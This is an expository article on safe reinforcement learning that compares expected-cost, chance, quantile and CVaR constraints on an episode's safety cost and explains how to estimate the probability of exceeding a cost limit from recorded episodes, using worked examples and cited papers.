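# Return densities in safe reinforcement learning and the probability of exceeding a safety cost limit

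## Cost returns, behaviour policies and return densities

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or control software, learns from experience which actions work. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment gives it a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, which may involve chance. An episode is one complete run of the task. The usual aim is to find a policy that maximizes the average total reward per episode.

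In safe reinforcement learning, an agent receives a safety cost at every step, separate from the reward. The task determines how that cost is calculated. In Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks for comparing methods, a robot crossing a cluttered floor incurs a cost for each kind of violation it commits in a step. A running robot incurs a cost of one for every step it moves faster than a set speed. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, let each episode of these tasks run for up to 1,000 steps and allow a total cost of 25. The running robot can therefore exceed the set speed in up to 25 steps of an episode and still count as safe.

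The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. "Markov" means that the current state and action settle the probabilities for the next state, whatever happened earlier. In the version that Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) use in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an episode has H steps, and each step brings a reward and a cost between 0 and 1. The sum of the rewards is the reward return, R. The sum of the costs is the cost return:

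G = g₁ + g₂ + … + g_H

The designer sets a cost limit b, the largest cost return that counts as safe, and looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[R] subject to E[G] ≤ b,

where E denotes the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce.

In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) call this limit on the average one of the most popular ways to write a safety requirement. They attribute its popularity to the fact that total cost has the same form as total reward, so a weighted sum of reward and cost is itself a reward that ordinary algorithms can maximise. But G varies between episodes, because the starting layout, the environment's response and the policy's choices can all involve chance, and a limit on E[G] leaves most of that variation unconstrained.

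### Two actions with the same average

Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well below a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit.

Suppose an agent's first action determines the cost of the whole episode, and the limit is 25. Action A costs 0 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1, while action B always costs 10. Both actions cost 10 on average, so every policy that mixes them does too, and the constraint E[G] ≤ 25 allows them all without distinguishing between them. But an agent that picks A with probability q exceeds the limit in a fraction 0.1q of its episodes, which ranges from 0 if it always picks B to 0.1 if it always picks A.

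### The behaviour policy and its return density

Learning by trial is a poor way to find out which actions are dangerous, so much of the work starts from recorded episodes, such as logs from an earlier controller. The policy that produced these episodes is the behaviour policy, written β. Wachi and colleagues assume that β generated each episode independently. The target policy, the one being evaluated for risk, may well differ from β, in which case the records need correcting for the difference. The definitions below concern β.

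In the example, suppose β picks A or B with equal probability. Then 45% of its recorded episodes have a cost return of 0, 50% have a cost return of 10, and 5% have a cost return of 100, which exceeds the limit.

A prediction made partway through an episode should use what has happened so far. Wachi and colleagues define the context, x, as the current state together with every past state, action, reward and cost in the episode. The context is only the starting state at the first step, but by step 300 it also includes 299 steps of history.

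Now write z = (R, G) for the pair of returns. The return density f(z | x) describes how z varies among the episodes that β would produce after context x. A density gives probabilities by area: the chance that z lands in some small region is roughly the density there multiplied by the size of the region. Formally it is a derivative. For the reward return alone, with R̂ as the random total and R as a particular value, the definition reads

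f(R | x) = d/dR P(R̂ ≤ R | x),

with probabilities computed under β, and Wachi and colleagues extend it from R to the pair z. A companion density, f(z | x, a), also fixes the next action a. After that one action β goes back to making the choices, so f(z | x, a) describes the result of taking a now and then carrying on as the recorded agent would have done. Averaging over the actions that β might take recovers the original density:

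f(z | x) = Σ β(a | x) f(z | x, a), summed over the actions a.

The same averaging applies to plain probabilities in the coin-tossing example, where the 5% chance of a cost of 100 is half of A's 10% plus half of B's 0%.

Wachi and colleagues use these densities to analyse return-conditioned policies, which imitate the recorded actions that led to a requested total z. They ask how far the average returns of such a policy fall from z, and the answer depends on the density at and around z. The density must be above zero at the start of the episode, since otherwise the records contain hardly any examples to imitate. It must also stay bounded and change little between z and nearby values. The part of the distribution beyond the limit b plays no special role in this analysis, and the paper's safety requirement is the usual one, E[G] ≤ b. The densities were not introduced to measure the risk of exceeding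 b, but they can be used that way because a density determines the probability of every region. However, the paper's theorem about target accuracy does not show that a fitted density will be accurate above b.

### From the density to the chance of exceeding the limit

The calculation takes two integrals. Integrating over all reward returns removes R from the pair and leaves the density of the cost return:

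f(g | x) = ∫ f(R, g | x) dR

The exceedance probability is the area under this cost density above the limit:

P(G > b | x) = ∫ f(g | x) dg, taken over all g > b.

Replacing f(z | x) with f(z | x, a) gives the probability of exceeding the cost limit after a particular action a. In the example, this probability is 0.1 after A and 0 after B, compared with 0.05 before β chooses an action.

G covers the whole episode, including the steps already behind the agent. The context contains those past costs, so part of G is already known. Let C be the cost so far and K the cost still to come. Then G = C + K, and G is greater than b exactly when K is greater than b − C:

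P(G > b | x) = P(K > b − C | x)

The remaining budget is b − C. If it falls below zero, the exceedance probability is 1, because costs are never negative and later steps cannot lower the total. If it is at least as large as the highest total cost the remaining steps could incur, the probability is 0. In between, the estimate changes as the episode unfolds, but under β its average value after the next step equals its current value. In the coin-tosser's case, the probability starts at 5%, becomes 10% or 0% once the coin has landed, and becomes 100% or 0% once the cost is known.

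Tracking the remaining budget can reverse a decision. Suppose the agent has already incurred a cost of 20 when it chooses between A and B, leaving a budget of 5. B is now certain to exceed the limit, while A still has a one in ten chance of exceeding it. B was the safe option when the agent had incurred no cost, even though the costs of the two actions and their averages have not changed.

Papers condition on different cost totals. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the cost-to-go, which is the total from the current step to the end of the episode, whereas the z in f(z | x) is the total for the whole episode. Converting a formula between the two conventions requires adding or subtracting C.

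Safe reinforcement learning methods used the remaining budget before it was combined with return densities. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) counts damage in whole units and adds to the state a budget that falls by one whenever damage occurs. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, also add the remaining budget to the state, and trace the idea to earlier work in control theory. To find policies that stay within the limit with probability one, they replace the ordinary objective with a heavy penalty as soon as the budget runs out. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left to cap the cost of the next action, and tightens the cap further in risky conditions.

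A budget is also far easier to handle than a full history. If the environment is Markov and the policy depends only on the current state and step number, the exceedance probability depends only on those two and the remaining budget. Recorded behaviour may also depend on earlier events. For example, a human driver might take extra care for a few minutes after each violation, so two moments with the same state and budget can carry different risks, depending on how recent the last violation was. The definition of context in Wachi and colleagues is wide enough to cover such a driver, but it makes the input to learn from much larger.

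A policy can keep its average cost within the limit and still exceed the limit in many episodes. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained several variants of one algorithm on a task in which a simulated car drives to a series of goals, again with a limit of 25. One variant, which constrained average cost, had a mean cost of 24.4, just inside the limit, but exceeded the limit in 36.4% of episodes. Those episodes had an average cost of 46.0, which implies that the other episodes averaged about 12. Another variant, whose constraint counted only the cost above the limit, had a mean cost of 11.0 and exceeded the limit in 9.4% of episodes.

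### Costs that come in lumps

The integral above assumes that the cost return has a density, but it often has none. A density spreads probability smoothly over a range, so it cannot give a positive probability to any single value. In the example, all the probability is on the values 0, 10 and 100. In the benchmark tasks, each step's cost is a count of violations, so an episode's total is a whole number, and for a careful policy a large share of episodes may cost exactly zero. One of the controllers that Tetteh and Fleming tested on a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah had a mean cost of zero, which means that every evaluation episode cost zero.

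The cumulative distribution function, F(g | x) = P(G ≤ g | x), avoids the problem. It exists for every random total, smooth or lumpy, and the exceedance probability is simply

P(G > b | x) = 1 − F(b | x).

For the coin-tosser, F jumps to 0.45 at a cost of 0, to 0.95 at 10 and to 1 at 100. At the limit of 25, F is 0.95, so the probability of exceeding the limit is 5%. When a single cost value can have positive probability, it also matters whether the inequality is strict. An episode that costs exactly 25 is within the limit, so a program that tests for "25 or more" will overstate the risk if some episodes cost exactly 25.

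Wachi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their densities can be ill-defined, and they apply their formula for return-conditioned policies only where it makes sense. Their requirement of a bounded density also rules out point masses, where a single return value has positive probability. The density can become ill-defined late in an episode even when the distribution of cost returns looks smooth at the start. If each step's cost is a fixed function of state and action, the context and action at the last step completely determine the cost return, so its conditional distribution is a point mass.

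Bai and colleagues use the probability that the returns exactly equal the target, rather than a density. This works for whole-number returns, but the probability is zero for continuous ones. Many tasks combine a continuous reward with a whole-number cost, and these can be described by a probability for each possible cost return and a density over the reward return given that cost return.

### Discounted and undiscounted totals

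The cost return G is an undiscounted sum, so a violation at step 900 counts as much as one at step 1. Reinforcement learning algorithms often use a discounted sum instead, which multiplies a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1. The discount keeps the total finite for tasks without an end, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the discounted form of the constraint as most useful in that case. For episodes with a fixed length and a fixed allowance, the discounted sum differs from the total that the allowance limits because it gives later costs less weight.

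The discrepancy is large with γ = 0.99, the value that Tetteh and Fleming use for their own controller. If an episode has 100 violations in its first 100 steps, each with a cost of one, its discounted cost from the start is about 63. If the same 100 violations occur in the steps just after step 500, the discounted cost is about 0.4. The cost return is 100 in both cases, four times the limit of 25, but only the first discounted total exceeds that limit. Many systems contain this mismatch. Tetteh and Fleming's distributional critics, learned models that predict the distribution of future cost from a given state and action, train on discounted costs, while the evaluation uses undiscounted totals. The critic's output still helps to compare actions at a given moment, but it does not directly give the probability that G exceeds the limit.

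Discounting also complicates the budget. Sootla and colleagues subtract each step's cost from the budget and then divide by γ, so that the same update rule applies at every step. Under this rule, a cost of one at the start of an episode grows to about 150 after 500 steps. Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared a similarly discounted running total with a plain one and found that the discounted version did substantially worse than all their other variants. They suggest that this is because the benchmark's limit applies to the undiscounted cost and because the growth of early costs widens the range of values the agent must learn to handle. They have no theoretical explanation for the difference and list it as an open question.

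### Randomness and ignorance

An exceedance probability of 5% means that, over many episodes, the policy will exceed the cost limit in about one in twenty. More data does not lower this probability, but it does reduce doubt about whether 5% is the right number. The literature calls the variation between episodes aleatoric uncertainty and the doubt about the fitted model epistemic uncertainty. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) attributes the first to inherent randomness and the second to insufficient training data.

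The risk of exceeding the cost limit is easy to confuse with uncertainty about an estimate, because both are expressed as probabilities. If an action A has an average cost within the limit but exceeds the limit in 10% of episodes, someone who records ten episodes has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35) of seeing no violation. A model fitted to those episodes could estimate the risk as zero, although it would still be 10%. Wachi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy their deployment method tries has an *average* cost within the limit. That probability concerns errors in estimating the averages from noisy trials. A policy that always chose action A would be certain to meet the requirement, yet would still exceed the limit in one episode out of ten.

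A common way to distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is to train several models on the same problem and compare them. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes a version for return distributions, in which disagreement between the models measures epistemic uncertainty and the spread of their averaged distribution measures aleatoric uncertainty. For example, ten models might all estimate the exceedance probability at 5%, or five might estimate it at zero and five at 10%. The average is the same, but in the second case the models disagree because the data don't show which estimate is right. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since models with the same design and training data can make the same error.

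Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, tested the return distributions learned by agents trained on small versions of Atari games. Prasad saved the simulator's state at chosen moments, restarted it 2,000 times for each of the agent's two best-rated actions, and compared the resulting returns with the learned distributions. Some of these distributions implied a strong trade-off in risk, with neither action better at every level of luck. Between 40% and 95% of the strongest trade-offs, depending on the algorithm and the game, did not exist in the environment, and training ensembles of models did not fix the problem. The test could detect real risk, since it confirmed 96–100% of the real trade-offs in an artificial corridor with built-in gambles of known size. The failure rate may differ for safety costs, because these were distributions of reward in games where chance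 seldom made one action riskier than another. But the spread of a learned distribution combined variation between episodes with the model's own errors, and its shape did not show how much came from each.

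## Choosing the safety requirement: average, probability or tail

Errors in a learned return distribution matter only in the parts of the distribution that the safety requirement depends on, so a designer should choose the requirement before fitting the distribution. An average depends on the whole cost distribution. The probability of exceeding the cost limit b depends only on F(b), the cumulative distribution function at that limit. A tail average depends on the costs of the worst episodes, which have the fewest records.

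Four requirements are in common use. Three of them also need a fraction δ, such as 0.1, which sets how many episodes may exceed the limit or how many of the worst ones to average:

- Expected-cost constraint: E[G] ≤ b
- Chance constraint: P(G > b) ≤ δ
- Quantile limit: q(1 − δ) ≤ b
- CVaR limit: CVaR δ ≤ b

The quantile q(p), which finance calls value at risk, is the smallest cost that G stays at or below with probability at least p:

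q(p) = min {g : F(g) ≥ p}.

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average cost of the worst fraction δ of episodes, so CVaR 0.1 is the average over the worst 10%. It also goes by the name of expected shortfall. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, show that it equals the average of the quantiles in the tail:

CVaR δ = (1/δ) ∫ q(u) du, taken from u = 1 − δ to u = 1.

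Replacing F(g) with F(g | x) gives the same four requirements for an episode already under way.

In the earlier example, action A has a safety cost of 0 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1, while action B always has a safety cost of 10. The limit is 25.

| Quantity | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 10 | 10 |
| Probability of exceeding 25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.9-quantile | 0 | 10 |
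| 0.95-quantile | 100 | 10 |
| CVaR 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| CVaR 0.2 | 50 | 10 |
| Markov's bound on the probability of exceeding 25 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

B meets every requirement. A meets the expected-cost constraint and a 10% chance constraint, but it fails a 5% chance constraint, and its CVaR 0.1 is four times the limit.

A's CVaR 0.2 is 50, because the worst 20% of episodes consist of the 10% that cost 100 and another 10% that cost nothing. A common shortcut is to average all the episodes at or above the quantile. Here the 0.8-quantile is 0 and every episode costs at least that much, so the shortcut wrongly gives 10, the overall average. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, avoided the problem by assuming that the distribution has no jumps. Acerbi and Tasche's definition works with jumps, because when many episodes have the same cost, it counts only the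 share of them that fits in the tail. It also makes CVaR change continuously with δ. A's quantile jumps from 0 to 100 as the level passes 0.9, but its CVaR is 10/δ for every δ from 0.1 upwards, so widening the tail from 10% to 11% lowers it only from 100 to about 91.

### Two ways to number a CVaR

The number attached to a CVaR has two meanings in the literature. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) uses it for the size of the tail, as Acerbi and Tasche do. Rockafellar and Uryasev use it for the complement, a confidence level that is usually 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) also uses the confidence level, so level α refers to the worst 1 − α of episodes.

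A fails the limit of 25 if "CVaR 0.9" means the average over the worst 10% of outcomes, which is 100, but passes if it means the average over the worst 90%, which is about 11.

The formula for the tail average is a better guide to the meaning of α than the wording around it. If the average is multiplied by 1/α, then α is the tail fraction, and if it is multiplied by 1/(1 − α), then α is the confidence level. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) divides by 1 − α in the formula but refers to the worst α-fraction of losses in the accompanying sentence. In papers about reward, the bad outcomes are the low ones, so *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) averages the lowest quantiles.

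### Which requirements imply which

The chance constraint and the matching quantile limit are the same requirement. F never decreases and is continuous from the right, so the costs g with F(g) ≥ 1 − δ are exactly q(1 − δ) and everything above it. The limit b is one of those costs exactly when q(1 − δ) ≤ b. But F(b) ≥ 1 − δ is another way of writing P(G > b) ≤ δ. Hence

q(1 − δ) ≤ b if and only if P(G > b) ≤ δ.

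Chow and colleagues accordingly use "chance constraint" as their name for a limit on value at risk.

When single cost values have positive probability, small changes in the definitions break this equivalence. Chow and colleagues write their chance constraint with P(G ≥ b), which counts a cost equal to the limit as a violation. If the limit were 10, every episode of action B would count as a violation, although all of B's quantiles equal 10. Acerbi and Tasche define an upper quantile as the point where F(g) first rises above p. Action A meets a 10% chance constraint but fails the same limit on its upper 0.9-quantile, which is 100.

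A CVaR limit implies the matching quantile limit. CVaR δ is an average of quantiles, none of them smaller than q(1 − δ), so the average cannot be smaller either:

q(1 − δ) ≤ CVaR δ.

If CVaR_δ ≤ b, then q(1 − δ) ≤ b, and so P(G > b) ≤ δ. The expected-cost constraint also holds, because the average cost of the worst episodes is at least the average over all episodes. The other three requirements do not imply the CVaR limit, since A meets all three at δ = 0.1 but fails the CVaR limit.

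A policy can meet the expected-cost constraint and fail the chance constraint, or the reverse. A policy that always picks A has an average cost of 10, which is below the limit of 25, but it fails a 5% chance constraint. A policy with a cost of 0 in 95% of episodes and 1,000 in the rest meets that chance constraint, but its average cost is 50, twice the limit.

### What a limit on the average guarantees

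An average does say something about the exceedance probability, because costs are never negative. Episodes above the limit make up a fraction P(G > b) of the total and each costs more than b, so they alone contribute at least b × P(G > b) to the average. Rearranging gives Markov's inequality:

P(G > b) ≤ E[G] / b.

For A and B the bound is 10/25 = 0.4, while the true probabilities are 0.1 and 0. The average alone cannot give a much better bound. If costs are whole numbers, any cost above 25 is at least 26, and a policy with a cost of 26 in 38% of episodes and 0 in the rest has an average just under 10.

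If a policy's average cost equals the limit, the Markov bound on its probability of exceeding the limit is 1, so the bound doesn't restrict that probability. With a limit of 25, for example, a policy that incurs a cost of 26 in 25 of every 26 episodes and 0 in the other has an average cost of 25. It satisfies the expected-cost constraint but exceeds the limit in 96% of episodes. Real policies tend to exceed it less often. For the two variants that Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained, the Markov bounds are 98% and 44%, while the measured rates are 36.4% and 9.4%.

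A designer could use the inequality to set a stricter limit on the average, E[G] ≤ δb. This enforces the chance constraint and even the CVaR limit, because the worst fraction δ of episodes contributes δ × CVaR δ to the average, so CVaR δ ≤ E[G]/δ ≤ b. But it is stricter than necessary. For a 5% chance constraint with a limit of 25, the average could be at most 1.25, and B would fail even though it never exceeds the limit.

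There is one case in which an average does the whole job. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, consider unsafe states that an agent cannot leave, such as a walking robot having fallen over. The agent incurs a cost of one on entering and nothing afterwards. The total is then 0 or 1, its average is the probability of failure, and a chance constraint becomes an expected-cost constraint with a limit of δ. (Their version weights episode lengths by a discount factor, but the idea is the same.)

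The cost must be counted only once per episode, because otherwise its expected value can exceed the probability of failure. In their survey of constraint formulations, Wachi and colleagues consider the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, which is never less than the probability of entering one. Limiting that number therefore also limits the probability, but can be far too strict. Suppose a robot enters an unsafe area in 1% of episodes and stays for 50 steps each time. The expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, ten times a limit of 0.05, although the probability of failure is 0.01. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that a constraint on a suitable cumulative cost can enforce a limit on the probability of leaving a safe region without being equivalent to that limit.

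The same method works for a limit on the cost return. If the state includes the remaining budget, a second cost signal can equal 1 at the step where the budget first falls below zero and 0 at every other step. Its average total per episode is then P(G > b). Mestres and colleagues get the same result without changing the state, because their constraint can use the average of any function of a whole episode, including one that is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. With either approach, the learner gets a nonzero signal at most once per episode, and that signal is the same for small and large violations.

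### Severity, strictness and ease of training

A chance constraint suits a failure that either happens or does not. Chow and colleagues recommend value at risk when the failure state is well defined, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. Mestres and colleagues, who trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, make the same case for limiting the probability of collision. Chow and colleagues also don't discount costs in their chance constraint because, they argue, later threats are often as important as current ones.

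For costs that come in degrees, P(G > b) is a poor measure because it is the same whether the bad episodes have a cost of 26 or 1,000. Once an episode has passed the limit, no later action can change its contribution, so training on the exceedance probability alone gives a policy no incentive to limit costs for the rest of the episode. It can also encourage gambling before the limit is passed, as in the earlier case of the agent that chooses between A and B after incurring a cost of 20. A has the lower exceedance probability, at 0.1 compared with 1 for B, but its CVaR 0.1 is a total cost of 120, compared with 30 for B. A is hard to defend if nothing in particular happens at a cost of 25.

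The robot-navigation paper on reachability verification applies a CVaR limit to graded costs like these. Its robot incurs a cost when it comes within a danger distance of an obstacle, and the episode ends if it reaches a shorter collision distance. The cost therefore builds up before any collision, and a higher total means the robot spent more time too close to obstacles.

Counting severity makes the requirement stricter, which can reduce reward. Suppose A earns more reward than B, and a policy picks A with probability q. The expected-cost constraint and the 10% chance constraint both allow q = 1, and the 5% chance constraint allows q = 0.5. The mixture's CVaR 0.1 is 10 + 90q, so a limit of 25 allows q = 1/6, and only 1.7% of episodes then exceed the limit. If A's bad outcome had a cost of 26 instead of 100, the CVaR would be 10 + 16q, and the same limit would allow q = 0.94 and violations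 in 9.4% of episodes. How far below 10% a CVaR limit keeps the violation rate therefore depends on how severe the violations are.

CVaR also works better than a quantile when costs have several sources. Suppose two independent hazards each cost 100 in 4% of episodes. Each has a 0.95-quantile of 0, but at least one occurs in 7.8% of episodes, so the 0.95-quantile of the combined cost is 100. Checking the hazards separately would miss this. The CVaR 0.05 is 80 for each hazard and about 103 for the combined cost, which is below the sum of 160. The CVaR of a total never exceeds the sum of the separate CVaRs, a property called subadditivity. Rockafellar and Uryasev list the lack of subadditivity among the defects of value at risk.

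The expected cost is the easiest to optimise, because it splits into one average per step. Quantiles are much harder. Rockafellar and Uryasev cite work showing that value at risk calculated from a set of sampled scenarios can have many local optima, and Wachi and colleagues report that most research on chance constraints over whole episodes relies on approximations or special assumptions. For CVaR, Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that avoids calculating the quantile first:

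CVaR δ = min over s of { s + E[max(G − s, 0)] / δ }.

Here s is a trial threshold, and the second term is the average amount by which the cost exceeds s, divided by δ. For A with δ = 0.2, setting s = 0 gives 0 + 10/0.2 = 50, and any s between 0 and 100 gives 50 + s/2, so the minimum is 50, as before. The expression is convex in s, so any local minimum is also the global minimum, and the smallest s that attains it is the quantile. Rockafellar and Uryasev's later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), extended the treatment to distributions with jumps, including those made up of a finite sample. If the cost is also convex in the quantities the designer controls, as in their portfolio problems, the whole optimisation is convex. Policies do not generally meet that condition, and Chow and colleagues prove only that their training methods converge to locally optimal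 policies.

At the same b and δ, a CVaR limit is the strictest of the four requirements. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Montenegro, Papini and colleagues, 2024) describes risk measures such as CVaR as a balance between expected costs, which may be an unreliable guide to safety, and chance constraints, which are difficult to use. This is a fair description of the mathematics, but not of how strict a CVaR limit is.

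### Weighting or comparing whole distributions

CVaR gives equal weight to every quantile in the tail and none to the others. A spectral risk measure, which Carlo Acerbi introduced in 2002, lets the designer choose the weights:

ρ = ∫ q(u) φ(u) du, taken from u = 0 to u = 1.

For costs, the weight φ(u) must be nonnegative, never decrease as u rises, and integrate to one. Constant weights give the average, and a weight of 1/δ on the top fraction δ gives CVaR. A single quantile does not qualify, because all its weight is at one point and falls to zero for worse episodes. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) and Foellmer and Weber's *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures* both explain that every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels.

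The simplest mixture combines the average with one CVaR. With equal weights on the average and CVaR 0.1, A scores 55 and B scores 10. A limit on a mixture is weaker than a separate limit on each part, because a low average can offset a high CVaR. With a limit of 25 on this mixture, a policy with an average of 5 could have a CVaR 0.1 of 45.

First-order stochastic dominance dispenses with a single score. One policy's cost is stochastically smaller than another's if its exceedance probability is no higher at *any* threshold:

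P(G₁ > g) ≤ P(G₂ > g) for every g.

Policy A dominates policy B if it is no more likely than B to exceed any cost limit. A's average cost, and every quantile, CVaR and spectral measure of its cost, are then no higher than B's, so the designer need not choose among these measures to compare the two. But many pairs of policies cannot be ranked by dominance. For example, A may be less likely than B to cost more than 5 but more likely to cost more than 50. Dominance is also relative, so a policy that dominates a reference policy that violates the limit in 30% of episodes could still violate it in 30% of its own.

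Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, apply the idea to training language models, with a learned score for the harmfulness of each response as the cost. Because dominance often leaves two distributions unranked, they use a softer measure, which adds up the gaps at the quantiles where the new policy's cost is lower than the reference policy's, and they require a minimum total. For the two actions, the total is 9 for replacing B with A (the cost is 10 lower at 90% of the quantiles) and also 9 for replacing A with B (the cost is 90 lower at the remaining 10%). A requirement of 9 or less would accept either replacement, even though replacing B with A raises the worst cost from 10 to 100. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not certify dominance, and they also propose a version that can put more weight on the high quantiles.

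### Two meanings of "with high probability"

Safety guarantees often come with a percentage, and two quite different claims can sound alike:

- The expected cost is within the limit, with 95% confidence.
- 95% of episodes are within the limit.

The first claim means that if someone repeated the data collection and training many times, at least 95% of the resulting policies would have an average cost within the limit. In the second claim, the percentage refers to the episodes of one trained policy. Always choosing A makes the first claim true and the second false. The policy that costs 0 in 95% of episodes and 1,000 in the rest makes the second claim true but the first false, because its average cost of 50 violates the expected-cost constraint.

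The algorithm in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) learns a model of the environment and has to keep the expected cost within a limit, d, throughout training. The paper describes this constraint as "not a guarantee that every realized trajectory has cost at most d", where a trajectory is the course of one episode. Its safety theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the expected-cost constraint holds for every policy tried in training and for the final one. That probability is over the randomness of learning and of sampling possible models.

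A guarantee can also combine a confidence level with a probability of violation. Vignola and colleagues describe an older method, scenario optimisation, which samples many scenarios and enforces the constraint in each. With high confidence over the random draw of scenarios, the resulting decision has a small probability of violating the constraint in a new scenario from the same distribution. The guarantee does not automatically extend to a real system that did not come from that distribution.

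Mestres and colleagues also combine a chance constraint, which allows violations in a set fraction of episodes, with a separate level of confidence that the constraint holds throughout training, within a margin of error. The margin depends on the bias of their estimates and the number of episodes they run per update. Confidence falls with each additional update the guarantee covers. For 95% confidence over 1,000 updates, each update could have a failure probability of only 0.00005.

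Checking even an expected-cost constraint requires an estimate. Vignola and colleagues point out that calculating the expected cost exactly would require averaging over infinitely many episodes, so their experiments use the mean cost of a finite number of separate test episodes.

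## Fitting the distribution of cost from recorded episodes

If a policy always starts from the same state, the share of its recorded episodes whose cost return is above the limit estimates the exceedance probability without a model. Counting episodes doesn't work partway through an episode, because a robot with continuous sensor readings hardly ever reaches the same context twice. A model can instead use similar contexts to predict the distribution of the remaining cost.

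The procedure is simplest when the policy being assessed also collected the data, so the behaviour and target policies are the same. For each step of each episode, the designer records the context x and the cost-to-go K, which is the sum of the costs from that step to the end of the episode. The designer then trains a model to predict the distribution of K given x by minimising a loss that compares its predictions with the recorded values. For a new context with cost C so far, the exceedance probability is the predicted probability that K exceeds the remaining budget, m = b − C.

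Two hundred episodes of 1,000 steps give 200,000 training pairs, but pairs from the same episode share most of their costs, so the data contain only 200 independent outcomes. For the same reason, a test set should consist of whole episodes. If steps from one episode appear in both the training and test sets, a model can look accurate because it has memorised how that episode ended.

### Complete totals and bootstrapping

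The most direct method is to train on the recorded cost-to-go, which is called Monte Carlo estimation. It needs no discounting or Markov assumption, and the context can include the full history. Its weakness is noise, because each recorded context provides only one draw from the distribution, and that draw depends on every chance event up to the end of the episode.

Bootstrapping replaces most of the recorded future with the model's own prediction. It relies on the distributional Bellman equation:

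K(x, a) =ᴰ g + γ K(x′, a′)

The symbol =ᴰ means "has the same distribution as". Here g is the immediate cost of action a, x′ is the next context, a′ is the policy's next action and γ is the discount factor. The cost limit applies to the undiscounted total, for which γ is 1. A training update takes one recorded step, copies the predicted distribution for the next context, multiplies its values by γ and adds g. It then moves the prediction for the current context towards the result.

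Since x′ and a′ can both be random, the right-hand side is a mixture of distributions, and a quantile of the mixture generally differs from the average of the separate distributions' quantiles. Suppose the next context is equally likely to be harmless, with no further cost, or risky, with a 20% chance of a further cost of 100. The 0.85-quantile is 0 in the harmless context and 100 in the risky one, so the average is 50. But the mixture has only a 10% chance of a cost of 100, so its 0.85-quantile is 0. A critic therefore has to propagate the whole distribution back through the episode, even if the designer wants only one quantile.

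Bootstrapping makes better use of episodes that share a state. Suppose 100 recorded robots pass through a doorway, 50 from the left and 50 from the right, and one in ten from each side then incurs a high cost. An estimate based on complete episode totals uses only the 50 episodes from the left to predict the risk for robots from that side, and has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. With bootstrapping, the prediction at the doorway uses all 100 episodes, and the standard error falls to 3 points. But bootstrapping is accurate only if the state at the doorway contains everything relevant to later cost. If the robots from the left have a damaged wheel that the state omits, their true risk might be 20% and that of the others 0%. Bootstrapping would assign 10% to both groups, and more data would not correct the error.

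Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, describe one-step bootstrapping as having low variance and high bias, and complete totals as the opposite. The n-step target falls between the two, adding up n recorded costs and then using the model's prediction of the remaining cost. They mix the targets for all n, with weight (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹ on each. Setting λ to 0 gives one-step bootstrapping, values near 1 approach complete totals, and 0.9 gives an average n of ten.

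Kim and colleagues compute the target distributions backwards from the end of the episode. At each step, they take the target distribution from the following step, discount it, add the recorded cost and mix in the one-step target. They then compress the result to a fixed number of equally likely values to limit memory use. They prove that repeated updates converge to the true distribution if the number of values is infinite.

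For a fixed policy with many complete episodes, fitting the distribution to the total cost of each episode is the safer starting point, because the main error is noise that shrinks with more data. Bootstrapping becomes more attractive when episodes are long or few, or when the policy keeps changing during training.

### A Gaussian for the whole distribution

The simplest model assumes that the cost-to-go is Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) uses a Gaussian cost critic to constrain the tail of the cost distribution.

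One way to fit such a model is to run two least-squares regressions, one on K and one on K², and to calculate σ² = E[K²] − μ². Bootstrapping works here too, because the average of (g + γK′)² depends on the next context only through the averages of K′ and K′². The exceedance probability is

P(K > m | x) = 1 − Φ((m − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. CVaR has a formula as well. For the worst 10% of episodes it is μ + 1.755σ.

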